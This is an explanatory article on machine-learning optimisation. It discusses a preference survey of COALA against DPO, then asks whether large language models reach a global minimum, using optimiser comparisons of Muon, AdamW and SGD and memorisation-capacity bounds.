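In a blind survey, 107 people preferred COALA's answers 39.1% of the time on the tutoring data and DPO's 28.8% of the time. COALA ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while the other methods used a 40 GB data-centre card.

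These results concern the quality of the answers and the computation needed to get them. They do not show whether DPO or fine-tuning reached a global minimum, because the methods minimise different objectives. Feng and Pilanci point out that a frozen model may lack the features needed to tell some answers apart, and optimising the head cannot supply them.

### Are large language models trained to a global minimum?

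Some trained networks are clearly not at a global minimum, because another optimiser reaches a lower loss with the same architecture and data. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to this loss. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 25 tokens.

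*When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) compares SGD with momentum against Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the singular values of each weight matrix's update. On a small image network, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, both reached nearly the same training loss. On a LLaMA model with 1.34 billion parameters, trained on one billion tokens of web text, the final validation loss was 3.22 with Muon and 6.22 with SGD (perplexities of 25 and 503).

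SGD is a weak baseline for language models, which developers more often train with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly at each step. The gap is smaller there but still clear. *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) reports these final perplexities for LLaMA models of four sizes on the same web text:

| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
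| 1 | 36.86 | 44.54 |
| 2 | 27.42 | 36.96 |
| 3 | 21.73 | 23.49 |
| 4 | 18.41 | 20.82 |

Muon's advantage in loss is between 0.08 and 0.30. The paper's own optimiser beat Muon on all four models, so the Muon runs were not at the minimum either. The pattern holds at a much larger scale. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained multi-billion-parameter models on trillions of tokens, and both Muon and SOAP, another recent optimiser, consistently beat AdamW.

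Most of these numbers are losses on held-out text, but a global minimum is defined by the loss on the training text. The difference has little effect on the ranking of runs that see each piece of text about once, and *When and Why Muon Wins* found the same ordering in the training losses of its two smaller language models.

The reason the slower optimisers end at a higher loss is less clear. They may be heading for a worse stationary point, or they may have run out of steps. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites earlier work in which Muon was up to twice as efficient as AdamW, measured by loss for a given amount of computation, which fits the second explanation. Outside language, *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) trained a model for 1,024 passes through its data, and Muon and SOAP still finished with a loss 18% lower than AdamW's.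 They kept a smaller advantage at equal running time.

All of these comparisons leave out the weight penalty, so they provide no evidence about the regularised objective. AdamW's weight decay does not correspond to a fixed penalty. The strength of weight decay does affect the result. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), one variant of Muon ended at almost the same loss with a weight decay of 0 or 0.1 and did worst with 0.5.

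A model's distance from its minimum depends on whether it is overparameterised. The 1.34-billion-parameter LLaMA had more weights than training tokens, so it could plausibly have memorised much of its text. In that case, the lowest possible training loss is far below 3.22, and even the Muon run ended far above it. A single pass through the data gives a model little chance to memorise.

Models trained on trillions of tokens are different because their training data seems to exceed what they can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured memorisation on synthetic data and found that it is roughly the smaller of the model's capacity and the information in the data. Ten billion 16-bit weights hold 160 billion bits, whereas two trillion tokens contain two trillion bits even if each token carries only one unpredictable bit. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also describes language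 modelling as underparameterised, but assumes this rather than measuring it.

Such a model cannot reach zero training loss, and its minimum loss is an unknown positive number. No test can currently establish whether a large language model has reached that minimum. The duality gap gives a lower bound for two-layer networks, but standard deep networks with softmax attention have no exact dual from which to compute it. The counting argument does give a bound, but it depends on how many unpredictable bits each token of real text carries, which nobody knows. If each token carries one, the weights can lower the average loss by at most 0.08 bits per token, so it cannot fall below about 0.92 bits. Changing the assumed number changes the bound by almost the same amount.
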